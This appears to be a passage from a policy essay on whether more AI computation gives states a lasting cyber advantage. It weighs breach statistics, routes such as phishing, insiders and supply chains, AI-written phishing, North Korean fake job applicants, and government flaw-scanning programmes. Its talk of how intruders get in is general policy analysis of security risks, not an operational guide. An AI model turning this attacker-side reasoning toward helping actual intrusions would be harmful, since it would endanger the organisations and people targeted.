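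In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a much larger gain, suggesting that AI could produce a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively. They also argue that national power will increasingly depend on how many advanced chips a country has, because capable AI agents can do the work of skilled people.

The cyberweapon is a possibility raised without evidence that anyone could build it. An attack on that scale would have to succeed against thousands of different systems at nearly the same time, which is least likely if their owners have repaired nearly all the flaws. The argument about chips doesn't depend on undiscovered flaws, though, because a state could use a very large number of AI agents to look for other ways in.

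### How intruders get in now

Figures on how attackers first get in vary by source. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, which attributed 20% of breaches to exploited software flaws, 22% to stolen or misused passwords and 16% to phishing (messages that trick people). Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, put the same three shares at 33%, 16% and 14% that year among cases where it could identify the way in. Exploited flaws rose to 31% in Verizon's 2026 report, but more than two thirds of breaches still began in some other way.

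Data on whole intrusions make software flaws look less important. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software. Weaknesses in how organisations check who is logging in played a part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. These figures are consistent with Verizon's findings, because an intruder can enter through a flaw and then use a stolen password to move through the network.

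Most exploited flaws already have a patch. Of the flaws first exploited in 2025, attackers used about 29% on or before the day their CVE entries appeared. If the same share applied to break-ins through software flaws, which nobody has measured, these early attacks would account for about 9% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Even if defenders removed every zero-day, the other 91% could still happen, and attackers who had relied on zero-days would look for other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers already switch between known flaws, passwords, deception, insiders and suppliers, choosing whichever is cheapest.

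These figures are a better guide to criminals than to spy agencies. Criminals attack many organisations and often reveal themselves by demanding money, while a careful spy may never appear in the data. The averages probably understate how often states use zero-days, since some of their targets don't make ordinary mistakes. States would therefore lose more than criminals if the supply of zero-days ran out.

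### What more computation would add to other routes

When software has few flaws left, an intruder can still look for unpatched equipment, careless settings, stolen passwords, people to deceive, insiders, suppliers with weak security or tampered hardware. No study has compared how much extra computation helps with each, so the last column below is a judgement based on what usually limits an intruder.

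| Route | What an intruder needs most | What ten times the computation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched equipment | A target that has not updated | Little, because cheaper models can often do the work |
| Wrong settings | Somebody's mistake | Little, once the exposed systems have been checked |
| Deception | Time to study and persuade people | Potentially a lot, if there are many targets |
| Stolen passwords | A leak, a seller or a victim | Some help in sorting what has been stolen |
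| Suppliers | Access to a trusted company | Some help in choosing and studying suppliers |
| Insiders | A willing or careless person | Little beyond finding candidates |
| Hardware | Access to a factory or a delivery | Little, except in studying designs |

The evidence is strongest for deception. CSIS cites Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. North Korean operatives have used AI to invent job applicants, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the work afterwards, with one person holding three or four jobs at once. Because AI replaces labour in these schemes, a state with more computation could run more false identities for longer. But convincing text takes little computation, so smaller groups can produce plenty of it too. The number of people worth deceiving is also limited, and each failed attempt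 may put the others on guard.

Attacks that use insiders or tampered hardware depend much more on access. Lohn points out that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have authorised access. AI could help a state decide whom to approach, but somebody still has to offer that person money or a convincing reason. Tampering with a chip requires access to people or places, which a data centre can't provide. Attacks through suppliers depend on both technical work and access. Breaking into a supplier may be a technical task, but it is useful because customers trust the supplier. NotPetya reached its first victims through a tampered update, and flawless code elsewhere would not have stopped that update.

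Governments already have many of these other resources. Lohn describes large teams with their own infrastructure, including networks that hide who is behind an attack. A government that found fewer flaws could shift its budget to these teams, so it would remain dangerous after the supply of flaws ran out. But that strength would come mainly from people, money and legal powers rather than from computation.

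The spread of AI may even reduce a state's lead on these routes. According to the security company CrowdStrike, cited by CSIS, groups with moderate resources gain most, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to act on a large scale. In one case, a single operator with two commercial AI tools broke into nine Mexican government agencies. CSIS also considered fully autonomous attacks largely aspirational, but the attack system that Google described in November has since made that view outdated. The conclusion about who benefits still holds, because that system targeted patched flaws and did not need a state's resources.

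The clearest exception is a "nobody but us" weakness in encryption that takes enormous computing power to exploit. Computing power is what limits attackers here, so a state's lead in it could last for years.

### Using the advantage for defence

Pilz and colleagues argue that a large investor near a performance ceiling can still be a useful defender, because it can run more copies of a model than anyone else. By this argument, a state could search for the last software flaws and report them. Extra searching therefore looks valuable for defence, although the same calculation makes it nearly useless for attack.

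In the earlier example, the makers have repaired 99 of a program's 100 equally hard flaws, and a rival that searches as well as they did has a 63% chance of knowing of an unrepaired one. If a state makes a second, independent search of the same size and the makers repair everything it reports, the rival's chance falls to about 1%. The state needs a method different enough from the makers' to avoid their blind spots, but it doesn't need ten times the computation.

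Ten times the effort does matter if some flaws are much harder to find than others. A state that kept its finds secret would hold about ten flaws instead of three. If it reported them, a rival spending as much as the makers would hold about 0.4 instead of three. The choice depends on whether seven more secret flaws are worth more to the country than denying its rivals nearly all of theirs. A country that relies heavily on the same software as its rivals has more to gain from reporting. These figures assume that repairs are complete and that everyone installs them, so they overstate the benefit of reporting where updates are slow.

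The United States has begun limited defensive scanning. By July CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), though it was unclear how much code the agency had covered. The test on classified systems served the same purpose. Both protect the government's own systems, whereas scanning widely used open-source software would protect everyone who installs the fixes, including people in countries that paid nothing. No company can charge everyone who benefits, which is the usual economic case for public funding.

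Computation would be a small part of the cost of finding and fixing flaws. In the earlier illustration, a campaign that scanned one project and produced 22 accepted fixes cost $92,800, of which the scan cost $10,000. If a government paid for 1,000 such campaigns, it would spend about $93 million and get 22,000 fixes. Scanning would cost $10 million, and most of the rest would pay people to check reports and to prepare, review and release repairs. A government that offered free scans without also funding this work could leave volunteers with more reports than they can handle.

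It would also need the maintainers' trust. They may hesitate to give early access to an agency that could keep a flaw secret for spying, and would probably cooperate more if the agency promised to report everything it found. Many maintainers live in other countries, so a rule like the June directive on foreign nationals could keep the best models from people who repair software that Americans use. More than 100 security experts asked the administration to lift that directive. They argued that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the restriction could therefore hurt defenders more than America's adversaries.
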